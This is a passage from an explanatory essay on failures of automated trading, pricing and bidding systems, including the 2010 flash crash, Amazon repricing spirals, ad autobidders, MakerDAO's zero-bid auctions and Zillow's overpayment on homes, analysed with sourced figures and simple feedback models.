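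Sell orders kept arriving, including small investors' stop-loss orders, which trigger a sale when a price drops to a chosen level. For some, the only bids were stub quotes, placeholder prices such as a penny that market makers post to satisfy a duty to quote at all times. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, went from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and back to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level, but over 98 percent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 percent of the 2:40 price.

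This part of the crash suggests that pausing for human review is not always safer. So many firms stopped their programs at once for people to review that almost no buyers were left. A firm's own pause removed its buy orders but left everyone else's sell orders in the market, whereas the exchange's pause in the E-mini stopped buying and selling together.

### Volume as a guide to liquidity

A target of 9 percent of volume is meant to speed up the sale when there are plenty of buyers and slow it down when there are few. This works as long as volume is a good guide to liquidity, which it wasn't on May 6.

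Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth, which the staff report compares to a game of hot potato. These few accounts were trading more than 1,900 contracts a second, while the whole E-mini market had averaged about 99 a second over the previous three days. The algorithm's formula counted this trading the same as real buying. At nine percent of volume, the 27,000 contracts called for 2,430 new sales, about 12 times the 200 contracts that the high-frequency traders had taken off the market.

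That burst ended a second before the pause, so most of its effect on the algorithm probably came afterwards. Trading between 2:41 and 2:44 may have mattered more. High-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts in that period while reducing their own holdings. At 9 percent of that volume, the algorithm would sell about 12,600 contracts.

A toy model shows how such a loop behaves. It is much simpler than the real market, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that without the algorithm, other people would trade V contracts a minute. Each minute the algorithm sells 9 percent of the previous minute's total, and each contract it sells prompts k further trades by others as they pass it along. One sale then adds 1 + k contracts to the volume, so:

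volume this minute = V + 0.09(1 + k) × volume last minute

The feedback gain, 0.09(1 + k), is the factor that multiplies a change on each trip round the loop. If the gain is below 1, volume settles at V divided by (1 − gain). With k = 4, the gain is 0.45 and volume settles at about 1.8 times V. With k = 9, the gain is 0.9 and volume climbs toward 10 times V, so the algorithm eventually sells ten times as fast as someone would expect from the market beforehand. Once k passes about 10.1, the gain is above 1 and volume grows until something outside the loop stops it.

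The same 9 percent setting can therefore be harmless or dangerous depending on how other traders behave, and whoever chooses the setting cannot know k in advance. Halving the target to 4.5 percent would bring the k = 9 case down to 1.8 times V. The model omits prices, which is a serious flaw, and treats k as constant, although the real figure must have changed from minute to minute.

The pace of the sale is consistent with some feedback but does not prove it. At the average volume of the previous three days, an algorithm with a 9 percent target would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken roughly 2 hours and 20 minutes to complete the order. The algorithm averaged about 2,700 a minute before the pause. However, volume for the whole of May 6 was more than double the usual level, and bad news from Europe must account for some of that.

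Kyle describes the same mechanism in the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* and thinks it probably made the temporary fall in price larger. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) calls it a "negative feedback loop", presumably because the results were bad. In engineering terms it is positive feedback, since each increase in volume leads to another.

### The part played by fast traders

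High-frequency traders were an obvious target for blame. Kirilenko and colleagues examined their role using records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including the buyer's and seller's accounts. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. They identified high-frequency traders and market makers from their behavior on the three days before the crash, so the crash could not affect which accounts went into those groups.

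The two groups' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, on May 6 or on the days before, while the order was for 75,000. Over the 13 minutes before the pause, investors who were building up or reducing large positions sold over 80,000 contracts net, while others of the same type bought only about 50,000. The gap of about 30,000 contracts was five times the most that these intermediaries held together. Kyle concluded that high-frequency traders' inventories were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

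Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether high-frequency traders changed their behavior as prices fell. These traders' holdings moved with prices from second to second in practically the same way during the fall as on the earlier days, but the market makers' pattern changed.

This does not fully clear the fast traders of blame. Even on ordinary days, they tended to sell just before small price drops. They did about 34 percent of all the selling that filled waiting buy orders, but 55 percent of it in the last 100 contracts before the price ticked down. This selling may do little harm when billions of dollars of buy orders are waiting, but much more when only $58 million is left. The fast traders also sold 2,000 contracts during the steep fall, while the market makers kept what they had bought until after the pause.

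Kirilenko and colleagues avoid causal claims because prices and holdings affect each other. The official staff drew on an early version of their study to describe the E-mini, so the agreement between the two accounts is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### A small order with a large effect

The official account is surprising because the $4.1 billion order was small relative to the market. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012) puts it at 1.49 percent of average daily volume, and compares the price falls in five crashes with those that different theories predict. A conventional rule of thumb is that selling 1 percent of a market's total value lowers prices by about 1 percent. By this rule, prices in the flash crash should have fallen 0.03 percent, but the E-mini fell 5.12 percent.

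Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that the conventional rule fails in busy markets because one day of trading in index futures is equivalent to many days in a single company's shares. By their reasoning, selling 5 percent of a day's volume in futures is like selling 5 percent of the daily volume in an ordinary stock every day for months. In their formula, the price effect rises with the order's share of daily volume, the market's total dollar volume and its volatility. Using figures fitted to about 400,000 trades in individual stocks, they predict a fall of 0.61 percent. This is 20 times the conventional estimate, but the actual fall was more than eight times as large as they predicted.

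They suspect that the speed of the selling explains the difference. This is conjecture, because the formula has no term for speed, but it has some support. By their estimate, orders this large should occur several times a year, and most of them evidently pass without a crash. Waddell & Reed's own earlier sale took hours.

Another of their five cases suggests that a person who sells with too little regard for price can produce much the same result as a program, although a program makes it easier. On October 22, 1987, three days after that year's stock market crash, a customer whom the press identified as George Soros placed an order to sell 1,200 index futures at any price down to 200. They had closed the previous day at 258. The price plunged to 200 within minutes of the opening, the same floor broker filled a second identical order, and the market recovered over the next two hours. The fall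 was 22 percent, compared with a prediction of 6.27 percent.

Aldrich and colleagues used a simulation to study the shortage of buyers. It has two fast traders and one ordinary trader who represents everybody else. When the price has dropped two steps over two turns, a fast trader sells to every buyer at the best available price and then offers to trade one step lower. The researchers ran 100 simulations at each setting and counted a crash when the price moved more than 5 percent within about a minute. There were no crashes when the ordinary trader took 80 percent of the turns, 53 when it took 50 percent, and 80 when it took 10 percent. When they made the ordinary trader more likely to sell, to represent Waddell & Reed, the counts rose to 2, 68 and 92.

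In this simulation, the loss of ordinary traders matters much more than the large sale. But the fast traders' rule nearly guarantees that they will pass contracts back and forth ("hot potato" trading) once ordinary traders leave, and the simulation treats the large sale as constant selling pressure that does not respond to volume. The simulation shows that the official explanation is possible, but it does not test the feedback between trading volume and the large sale.

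Aldrich and colleagues also compared May 6 with August 9, 2011, another day of severe market stress, when the Chicago exchange received more order messages than on any previous day. Prices followed a similar path for much of the afternoon, but there was no flash crash, so market stress and heavy message traffic were evidently not enough to cause one on their own.

### Two prices for the same index

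Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, suggest that the E-mini became cut off from the stock market. They had Waddell & Reed's trading records and compared E-mini prices with those of SPY. A large seller of E-minis can normally reach buyers in both markets, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell SPY. During the crash this arbitrage stopped working, and the seller had to rely on whoever was still buying E-minis.

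At the widest point, a trader could buy the E-mini for over 1 percent less than buyers were bidding for SPY, as Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. Both track the same index, so buying the E-mini and selling SPY offered a nearly risk-free profit, but for several minutes too few traders did this to close the gap. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the break between the two markets cost Waddell & Reed, whose order was a possible cause of the crash, between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2 to 6 percent of the order's value.

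Yueshen compares the break to the mild tremor that arrives before the damaging waves of an earthquake. Menkveld and Yueshen date the break to roughly 2:44:27, according to Aldrich and colleagues, but the steep fall had begun at about 2:41. The break could therefore help explain the last and fastest minute of the crash, but not its start. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

It is also unclear why arbitrage failed. Aldrich and colleagues had every order message from the Chicago exchange and from Nasdaq, timed to the millisecond or better. Until the pause, orders for SPY on Nasdaq kept responding to E-mini price changes within 7 or 8 milliseconds, close to the minimum the speed of light allows, so the computers and cables seem to have been working. After the pause, that response disappeared until about 2:55. The researchers suspect that arbitrageurs had bought so many E-minis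 on the way down that they were reaching their risk limits. If so, limits that were sensible for each firm again kept buyers out of the market when they were most needed.

### The case against Sarao

In 2015 the US government added another possible cause. The Justice Department and the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of spoofing, which means placing orders without intending to trade, to mislead others about supply and demand. Sarao's program allegedly kept large sell orders a few steps above the market price, where nobody was likely to accept them. The CFTC put these orders at $170 million to more than $200 million on the day of the crash and said they made up 20 to 29 percent of all waiting sell orders for a time. If other firms' programs treated these orders as a sign of heavy selling to come, Sarao was exploiting signals those programs relied on.

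Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders that far from the market price have much effect on it. Over 34 trading days, they compared the imbalance between waiting sell and buy orders with the price change over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 sell contracts at the distance Sarao typically used was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percent. The E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the crash. In this test, the effect was statistically significant only if the sample included May 6.

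This is good evidence that Sarao's orders did not steadily push the price down by anything like 5 percent. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the orders set off a collapse in an already fragile market, because an average over 34 days could easily miss a one-time response. Aldrich and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out, but add that, by the government's own account, Sarao did the same thing on many other days when nothing comparable happened.

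### The five-second pause

The official staff thought the pause gave selling pressure time to ease and buyers time to return. The timing looks persuasive because the E-mini had been falling for over four minutes and began to recover shortly after trading resumed.

Aldrich and colleagues have doubts. They noticed that from 2:42:45, some SPY trades made away from the exchanges reached the public price feed late. The rules then gave firms 90 seconds to report such a trade before they had to mark it as late. For about three and a half minutes, the feed mixed current prices with old ones, so prices seemed to jump up and down. A program reading it might reasonably have stopped trading because it could not tell which price was right. According to Aldrich and colleagues, the market kept falling for about 15 seconds after E-mini trading resumed, and began to recover only when the late reports briefly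 stopped.

They call this finding preliminary and accept that the late reports may have been a result of the rush. The timing they give is also hard to reconcile with the staff report, which puts the E-mini's lowest price of the day in the seconds before the pause. No one knows what would have happened without a pause. Buyers might have come back anyway once prices were 5 percent lower.

In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC Commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". Most of the explanations can be true together. A hurried sale in a thin market could have set off the fall, with the volume loop and the broken arbitrage making it worse. Researchers have not established whether prices would have collapsed without Waddell & Reed's order, or how much each of the other factors added. They do not have the code of the programs trading that day, and they cannot repeat the afternoon's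 trading to test the explanations.

### The five questions

The execution algorithm followed a fixed rule that set its overall pace at 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price. It may have made some choices in placing individual orders. Kirilenko and colleagues quote Menkveld and Yueshen's data showing that about half were limit orders, which set a minimum price. Some of the high-frequency traders' programs may well have been optimizers, but it is impossible to tell without their code.

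Whether the 9 percent target was a misspecified goal or an ordinary bad setting depends partly on what Waddell & Reed wanted. If it wanted to sell without disturbing the market, the target was a poor substitute for that aim, because the program's own sales helped to raise trading volume, which was supposed to show how much the market could absorb. This is close to what people who worry about AI have in mind, except that the program did not look for ways to raise volume. On a quiet day, the same formula would have sold the contracts slowly without anyone noticing.

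Waddell & Reed had taken account of price in its earlier sale, and a minimum price or a cap on contracts per minute would have interrupted the loop. Kyle and Obizhaeva also point out that sellers in such cases either misjudged the cost of trading or were willing to pay it. If the firm mainly wanted to finish before the close, the target suited its purpose, and much of the harm fell on other people. "Bad setting" seems the better description, because the target probably differed from what the firm wanted but no search exploited the difference.

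A program that actually optimized for the best price would probably have sold the contracts more slowly, because selling so fast seems to have cost the firm money. More optimization might therefore have done less harm in this case, but only with a better goal. A program that optimized only for matching 9 percent of volume would not have slowed down to get a better price.

After the pause, the algorithm kept selling with the same target, faster than before, and the E-mini did not crash again. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers, or automatic pauses, for individual stocks. Sudden swings since then, including one in US Treasury bonds in October 2014, involved other markets and other traders, so they are not examples of one program getting around a new restriction.

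The steepest part of the E-mini's fall lasted about four and a half minutes and ended because of either the automatic pause or the return of buyers. The algorithm stopped when it had sold all 75,000 contracts, and nothing in the official summary suggests that anybody switched it off. That evening the exchanges canceled trades made at prices 60 percent or more away from the 2:40 level, so an investor who had sold at a penny got the shares back, but one who had sold at half the earlier price did not.

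## Pricing spirals and runaway bids: feedback between automated rules

Researchers have to reconstruct the feedback in the flash crash from trading records, and they cannot say how strong it was. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs formed a much simpler feedback loop on Amazon, where anyone could see the prices. Michael Eisen, a biologist, watched the prices for more than a week and worked out both programs' formulas.

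### The $23.7 million book

Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a researcher in his lab looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. The site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. When Eisen reloaded the page the next day, both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

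Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. So over a full round, bordeebook's price changed as follows:

new price = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × old price = 1.2684 × old price

The feedback gain is 1.2684, so the price rose by almost 27 percent each round and doubled about every 2.9 rounds (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.2684 ≈ 2.915).

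When Eisen first looked, bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95. Ten rounds of repricing multiply that by 10.781, which gives a price about $40 above the actual peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18. Rounding in the two pricing factors easily accounts for the difference. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. If the spiral started from a similar price and ran at the same pace, prices had been climbing for about six weeks before anyone in Eisen's lab noticed.

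Eisen could see the prices and the sellers' customer ratings, but not their programs or their reasons. He presumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. A rule that always sets a higher price than the competition is harder to explain. Eisen's preferred guess was that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in. Charging 27 percent more would then cover the purchase and leave a profit. He also considered that some buyers might pay more for a seller with a long record of good ratings, which would fit the prices too.

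He also inferred how the spiral ended. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) states as fact that profnath noticed the problem. Profnath probably did, since neither formula could have lowered the price from $23 million to $106.23, but an automatic check might have lowered it instead.

Loops of this kind can also push prices down. Only a gain of exactly 1 leaves prices unchanged. If both sellers had used profnath's factor, the gain would have been 0.9983 × 0.9983, or 0.9966, and the price would have fallen toward zero. A $100 book would take about 2,700 rounds to reach one cent, which is more than seven years at one round a day but less than two days at one round a minute.

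A price cap in either seller's program would have stopped the upward spiral. If bordeebook's program had capped its price at $200, profnath's price would have settled at $199.66. With the same cap in profnath's program instead, bordeebook's price would have settled at $254.12. Either seller could have set a cap without knowing the other's formula, or even that a loop was possible.

Eisen reported no sale at these prices, and it is hard to imagine one. A posted price is only an offer, so every potential customer could in effect review the program's output and refuse it before it did damage. This check fails when prices are too low, because customers have no reason to refuse.

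### Goods for a penny

On December 12, 2014, thousands of items on Amazon's UK site went on sale for a penny. The sellers all used RepricerExpress, a program that automatically keeps prices competitive. The fault lasted from 7 to 8 p.m., according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014).

Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributes the price drops to a self-reinforcing loop, which would make this the fly book's price spiral in reverse. The timing raises some doubt, because going from £15 to a penny in steps of 1 percent takes about 728 cuts, or one every five seconds for an hour. Larger steps would need fewer cuts, but a fault that sent prices straight to the minimum would explain that evening's events equally well. The software firm's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, apologized and said the firm was still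 looking for the cause, ABC7 reported.

Small businesses bore most of the losses. Craig Constantinides, who owned a video game shop, told Channel 4 News that his company had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods. Judith Blackford, who sold fancy dress costumes, asked Amazon to cancel her orders but kept receiving new ones for a penny each, and feared bankruptcy by the end of January. *Software error sparked exceptional Amazon sales* (Van Looveren, 2014) reports that Amazon also kept its fees, so sellers paid more on a sale than they received.

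Amazon said it had canceled the "vast majority" of the orders, according to Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014). But some customers left bad ratings, and one seller told EcommerceBytes that some businesses had already lost the "Buy Box", the position that makes a seller the default choice for a product, because of them. A similar fault in 2012 had reportedly affected 100 merchants. A minimum price for each item, enforced outside the repricing software, would have limited the damage whatever caused the fault.

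These cases are memorable for their ridiculous prices, but ordinary automated pricing looks quite different. In *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) followed 1,641 best-selling products for four months and found more than 500 sellers whose prices closely tracked a reference, such as the lowest price or Amazon's own. These sellers won the Buy Box more often than others, even when they weren't the cheapest, which makes Eisen's second guess about bordeebook a little more believable. But best sellers attract many competitors and constant attention from customers, unlike an out-of-print book with two new copies for sale. The study therefore cannot show how often spirals occur among obscure listings, where they are most likely.

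### From a target to a bid

When someone opens a page or types a query, an online advertising platform runs an auction for the advertising space. An advertiser cannot bid by hand in millions of auctions, so it gives the platform a budget and a target, such as paying no more than $2 per purchase on average. A program called an "autobidder" then chooses the bids, searching for ones that fit both.

*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) describes how an autobidder chooses its bids. It first estimates the chance that each click will lead to a purchase. It then forecasts how many clicks it would win at different bids and what they would cost. Finally, it looks for the bids that produce the most purchases while keeping the average cost within the target.

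A common shortcut is for an autobidder to calculate each click's value from the target cost per purchase, then multiply every value by the same number to set its bids. If the target is $2 and 5 percent of clicks lead to a purchase, a click is worth 10 cents. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the next-highest bid, an autobidder with a multiplier of 1 bids 10 cents and might win 100 clicks at 6 cents each. It would then have spent $6 on five expected purchases, or $1.20 each.

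This is below the target, so the autobidder raises its multiplier. Once the multiplier is slightly above 1.4, the autobidder wins another 100 clicks at 14 cents each. It has now spent $20 to get ten purchases, or $2 each. When the average goes over the target, the autobidder lowers the multiplier.

The last five purchases cost $2.80 each. An advertiser that loses money on any sale costing more than $2 wouldn't want them, but a target for the average cost allows them. The optimizer routinely uses this gap between the stated goal and the advertiser's interest. Paes Leme and colleagues suggest that firms accept average targets partly because they can easily check them. The cost of the most expensive purchase is noisier, and some advertising channels don't supply it.

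A change at Google shows how much can depend on a target that nobody has reviewed for a while. Campaigns with limited budgets had often done better than their targets. From August 17, 2026, Google made its bidding follow the stated target more closely. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign that has a target of $10 per sale but has been paying $5. If the advertiser does nothing, the cost per sale moves toward $10.

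Google said the change would make results more predictable when advertisers adjusted their budgets. Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* adds that it would not directly increase spending. But the same spending can buy far fewer sales, since $1,000 pays for 200 sales at $5 each but only 100 at $10. Google warned advertisers and gave them a tool for lowering their targets, but did not lower any automatically.

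The advertising technology firm smec found that budget-limited campaigns lost a 20 percent surplus in return on ad spend within three weeks (Rijo, 2026, *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds*). One British homeware retailer's cost per click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week.

The harm came mainly from Google changing what the bidder aimed for, rather than from a stronger optimizer. A program that sought the most sales within both the budget and the target would have kept paying $5. Advertisers could leave the target loose while the budget was keeping costs down, but after the change the loose target affected what they paid.

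### Meta's lost cost caps

On April 23, 2023, the same sort of slack cost Meta's advertisers far more. They normally controlled spending with a cost cap, a strict limit on what they would pay for a result such as a sale. AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch* reports that many set their daily budgets at 10 to 20 times their expected spending, so that a sudden rush of profitable customers wouldn't exhaust the budget.

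That Sunday the cost caps stopped working. AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* reports that the worst of the failure came between about 2 and 8 a.m. Eastern time, when most customers were asleep. One advertiser who usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday checked his phone at 9 a.m. and found that $60,000 was gone, with no sign of sales or visits to his site.

AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn't) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* describes a woman who sold homemade clothes and usually spent $50 to $150 on ads. Her daily budget was $10,000, and Meta charged her $12,500. Meta's rules let it spend up to 125 percent of a daily budget, so the limit apparently stopped spending at exactly $12,500, and Meta could maintain that it had followed its rules. The limit didn't protect her because she had set her budget for the best day she could imagine and assumed the cost cap would control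 spending on all the others.

The accounts conflict on whether the fault affected campaigns with cost caps. MediaPost's *Advertisers advised to pursue Meta for refunds* reports that it did not. AdExchanger's version seems better supported, because it drew on several advertisers and agencies and its figures match the 125 percent rule, but some capped campaigns may have been unaffected. AdExchanger linked the fault to a Meta product that steers customers from the web to an app. Meta said only that there had been a technical issue in its automated systems.

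Prices rose as well as spending. Among about 3,000 advertisers tracked by the data firm Varos, 36 percent paid at least double the usual price to show their ads. Varos's chief executive, Yarden Shaked, called it a "bidding war for nothing." A feedback loop could explain the increase. If many autobidders lose their caps at the same time, each one's higher bids raise the price for the rest. Meta has not published enough detail to confirm this, and a simple error in the bids would also raise prices.

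Six agency executives told AdExchanger that Meta had led them to expect refunds of around half to two-thirds of the day's spending, probably as advertising credit. Some refunds began arriving on May 12, but the amounts were inconsistent and smaller advertisers complained of delays, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*. Meta rejected the clothes seller's first refund request, and she was borrowing to cover the shortfall.

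Smaller overspends have continued. On Valentine's Day 2024, Meta's automated tools used about 75 percent of two clients' daily budgets within a couple of hours, a marketing agency's co-founder told The Verge (*Meta’s ‘set it and forget it’ AI ad tools are misfiring*, 2024). In Marketing Brew's *‘It can crush our business’* (2024), the co-founder of a supplement company described a campaign that normally spent about $280 an hour suddenly spending $6,000. Meta denied that such faults were becoming more common. In December 2021, Google confirmed a fault in two of its automated bidding strategies, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Spending Bug Again This Time Impacting tROAS*. Nearly all of these figures come from advertisers who had lost money and wanted it back, so they are a poor guide to how often automated bidding fails.

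Platforms still treat many limits as flexible. According to Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget*, advertisers cannot opt out of spending above the daily average, although Google caps the monthly total and credits any excess. In October 2026, Google introduced a control that lets advertisers limit the share of spending that goes to its Display network, but only on a "best-effort basis" (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads lets advertisers cap Display spend, on a best-effort basis*). Software is also gaining control of more settings. Rijo (2026) reports in *The week AI agents got the ad account* that a new interface at the social network X has ten tools that let AI agents make changes directly in live, funded advertising accounts.

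### Collateral for nothing

In March 2020, bots won millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency by bidding almost zero in auctions run by MakerDAO, a lending system that operates through programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Borrowers lock up ether, Ethereum's currency, and receive Dai, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. If the ether's value falls below 150 percent of the debt, the system auctions it to recover the debt and a 13 percent penalty. The borrower keeps whatever is left.

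The bidders, called keepers, use bots. *StableSims* (2022) explains that the auction had no meaningful minimum price and that a keeper could open with a bid close to zero. The design relied on other keepers to bid more.

On March 12 the price of ether fell 43 percent, from $194 to $111. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* reconstructs what followed. So many people tried to move money that the network clogged, and the average transaction fee rose more than sixfold. Updates to MakerDAO's price feed were delayed, so it still showed $166 when ether was trading at around $130. When the feed caught up, the recorded price dropped by over 20 percent in one step, and many vaults went to auction at once. Some borrowers had software that was supposed to add collateral or repay debt in time, but it reacted too late because it relied on the same feed.

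Only about four keepers were active, according to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020). The Maker Foundation ran one of them, but its bot couldn't bid for several hours because of technical problems. Another keeper ran out of Dai. The remaining two submitted bids a fraction above zero, and often nobody outbid them. *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020) attributes the shortage of bidders to high fees.

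MakerDAO counted 4,447 auctions. About a third of them, 1,462, were won with near-zero bids, according to ForkLog, which cited the research company Whiterabbit. Glassnode valued the ether sold this way at more than $8 million. At $130 per ether, a standard lot of 50 ether was worth about $6,500.

The auctions left a shortfall of about 5.4 million Dai. MakerDAO covered most of it by creating and selling new MKR tokens, which diluted the existing holders, who govern the system. Borrowers lost the part of their collateral that should have been returned to them. For example, a vault with $13,000 of ether at the 150 percent collateral minimum would have a debt of $8,667, or $9,793 with the penalty. The borrower would get back about $3,200 after a fair auction, but nothing after a zero bid.

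MakerDAO said there was too little evidence to tell whether this was an attack. Either way, those who bid zero broke no auction rule. They only had to pay fees high enough to get through the queue.

MakerDAO soon raised the maximum lot from 50 to 500 ether and made the auctions longer. This reduced the number of auctions and gave slow bidders more time, but a keeper with no competition could still win for almost nothing. A later redesign started each auction at a price based on the price feed and limited how far the price could fall before someone had to restart the auction. *StableSims* concludes that a sale far below the market price became impossible. However, the new design relies more on the price feed, which had been about $36 too high on March 12.

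### Bidders that never settle

Software faults or a jammed network set off most of these failures. Paes Leme and colleagues studied what happens when every autobidder works as intended. In their model, each autobidder raises its multiplier while it is under its target and lowers it when it has paid too much. They proved that with two bidders the multipliers always settle, provided that the multipliers don't grow without limit and no single item matters much.

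Three bidders can raise and lower their bids in a repeating cycle. Suppose there are three items, each worth 2 to one bidder and 1 to another. The bidder with the higher value usually wins, and the other's bid sets the price. If bidder 1 raises its multiplier, bidder 2 has to pay more for the item they both want, so it lowers its own multiplier. That makes bidder 3's item cheaper, so bidder 3 raises its multiplier. Bidder 1's item then costs more, so bidder 1 lowers its multiplier, and the sequence repeats with the increases and decreases swapped.

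Each link in this ring reverses the direction of a change. After three reversals, an increase comes back as pressure to decrease, which keeps the bids oscillating, while after four it comes back as pressure to increase further. In simulations, a ring of four bidders settled with multipliers alternating between high and low around the ring, while a ring of five kept cycling. Nine bidders in linked rings produced a pattern that never exactly repeated.

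Nothing in the booksellers' formulas stopped prices from rising, because both worked the same way at $10 and at $10 million. Autobidders have targets that eventually reverse the direction of their bids. Paes Leme and colleagues show that even while bids cycle, each bidder meets its target on average over time, as long as its multiplier stays within bounds. Advertisers in this model might therefore see erratic prices from hour to hour and still get what they had asked for over a month, unlike in the Sunday incident at Meta.

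In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved the stronger result that the multipliers can behave chaotically. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow so quickly that long-range prediction becomes practically impossible. They showed how to design a market's items, values and minimum prices so that the multipliers imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behavior, to any desired accuracy. If bidders adjust in separate steps instead of continuously, two bidders and two items are enough for chaos, but only when the steps are large. Large steps can make a bidder overshoot its target, then overshoot again in the other direction.

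These results depend heavily on their assumptions. Both papers assume that every autobidder knows exactly what each item is worth to its advertiser, and that the items, values and targets never change, whereas real ones change all day. Most of the results also depend on second-price auctions. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that under first-price rules, where winners pay their own bids, the same bidding method always settles, although it may no longer be the best method. In one simulated market, making the price just 15 percent first-price stopped the cycling.

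Simple optimizers that each do their job can therefore produce a market that nobody can forecast. Both papers use constructed markets, so how often this happens in real advertising is unknown. An unpredictable market is also not necessarily wasteful. Anagnostides and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, under closely related bidding methods, a standard measure of the total value advertisers receive stays at or above half its maximum, whether or not the bids settle.

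### The five questions

The booksellers used fixed rules, and RepricerExpress probably did too, though its makers never published the cause of the fault. The trouble came from missing or broken price limits. A program that searched for the most profitable price would be very unlikely to set a price of $23 million for a book that was available used for $35.54. Programs that learn from their sales can instead keep prices high by learning not to undercut each other. After profnath's reset, bordeebook's formula was still running. If profnath's had stayed in place as well, the two fixed formulas alone would have restarted the spiral from $134.97.

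Meta's fault is harder to classify because autobidders are optimizers. The system lost a constraint and kept searching, as in the printer factory problem from operations research, except that here the money was spent before anyone saw the plan. But advertisers received hardly any sales, so the bidding was failing at its own goal as well as overpaying, and the system went back to normal once the caps were restored. This suggests a software fault, possibly made worse by the search. Google's 2026 change involved a real gap between the stated target and the desired one, which an advertiser could close by entering a lower number.

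The MakerDAO case comes closest to edge instantiation. The highest bid won, even if it was almost nothing, and someone, or some program, exploited this extreme case hundreds of times. It is unclear whether the bots discovered it by searching or their owners told them to bid zero. Either way, the bots served their owners well, and the flaw was in the auction's rules. The case is therefore more an example of people exploiting a badly protected system than of a program escaping its designers' intentions. More capable bots could have made the outcome worse by helping the zero bidders win more auctions, or better by helping rivals outbid them. The first repair still let near-zero bids win, and the redesign prevented this by tying the price to the market.

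The failures also differed in how much people could undo. Nobody had to undo anything after the fly book. Amazon canceled most of the penny orders within days, but not those already shipped. Meta's fault lasted about six hours, and its refunds took weeks. At MakerDAO, the near-zero winning bids stopped several hours into the crash, when other keepers found more Dai and started bidding again. No exchange had the power to cancel the sales, and at the start of April the MKR holders were still debating whether to compensate the borrowers.

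## Zillow's home buying: acting on a model's own errors

In 2021 Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars on houses it had bought for more than it could resell them for. A typical overpayment was probably a few percent of the price, which is hard to spot one house at a time, unlike a $23.7 million price for a book. Zillow is therefore the case closest to the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best on noisy estimates tends to turn out worse than estimated.

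### Why a buyer gets the homes it has overvalued

Suppose a company makes offers on homes that are each worth $300,000. Its estimates are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $15,000, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within $15,000 of the true value. The owners know exactly what their homes are worth and accept any offer at or above that amount.

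If the company offers its estimate, owners accept when the estimate is too high, which is half the time. The average error in that half is 0.798 × $15,000, or about $12,000. The company therefore buys only homes it overvalued, even though its estimates are unbiased across all homes.

A safety margin helps less than one might expect. If the company offers its estimate minus a margin m, owners accept only when the error is larger than m:

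average overpayment = σ × φ(z) ÷ (1 − Φ(z)) − m, where z = m ÷ σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of the area under that curve beyond z. With a $15,000 margin, z is 1 and about 16 percent of owners accept. The company overestimates those homes by $22,900 on average, so it still overpays by about $7,900. A $30,000 margin cuts the overpayment to $5,600, but only 2 percent of owners accept. No margin makes this business profitable, because an owner who knows the exact value never sells for less.

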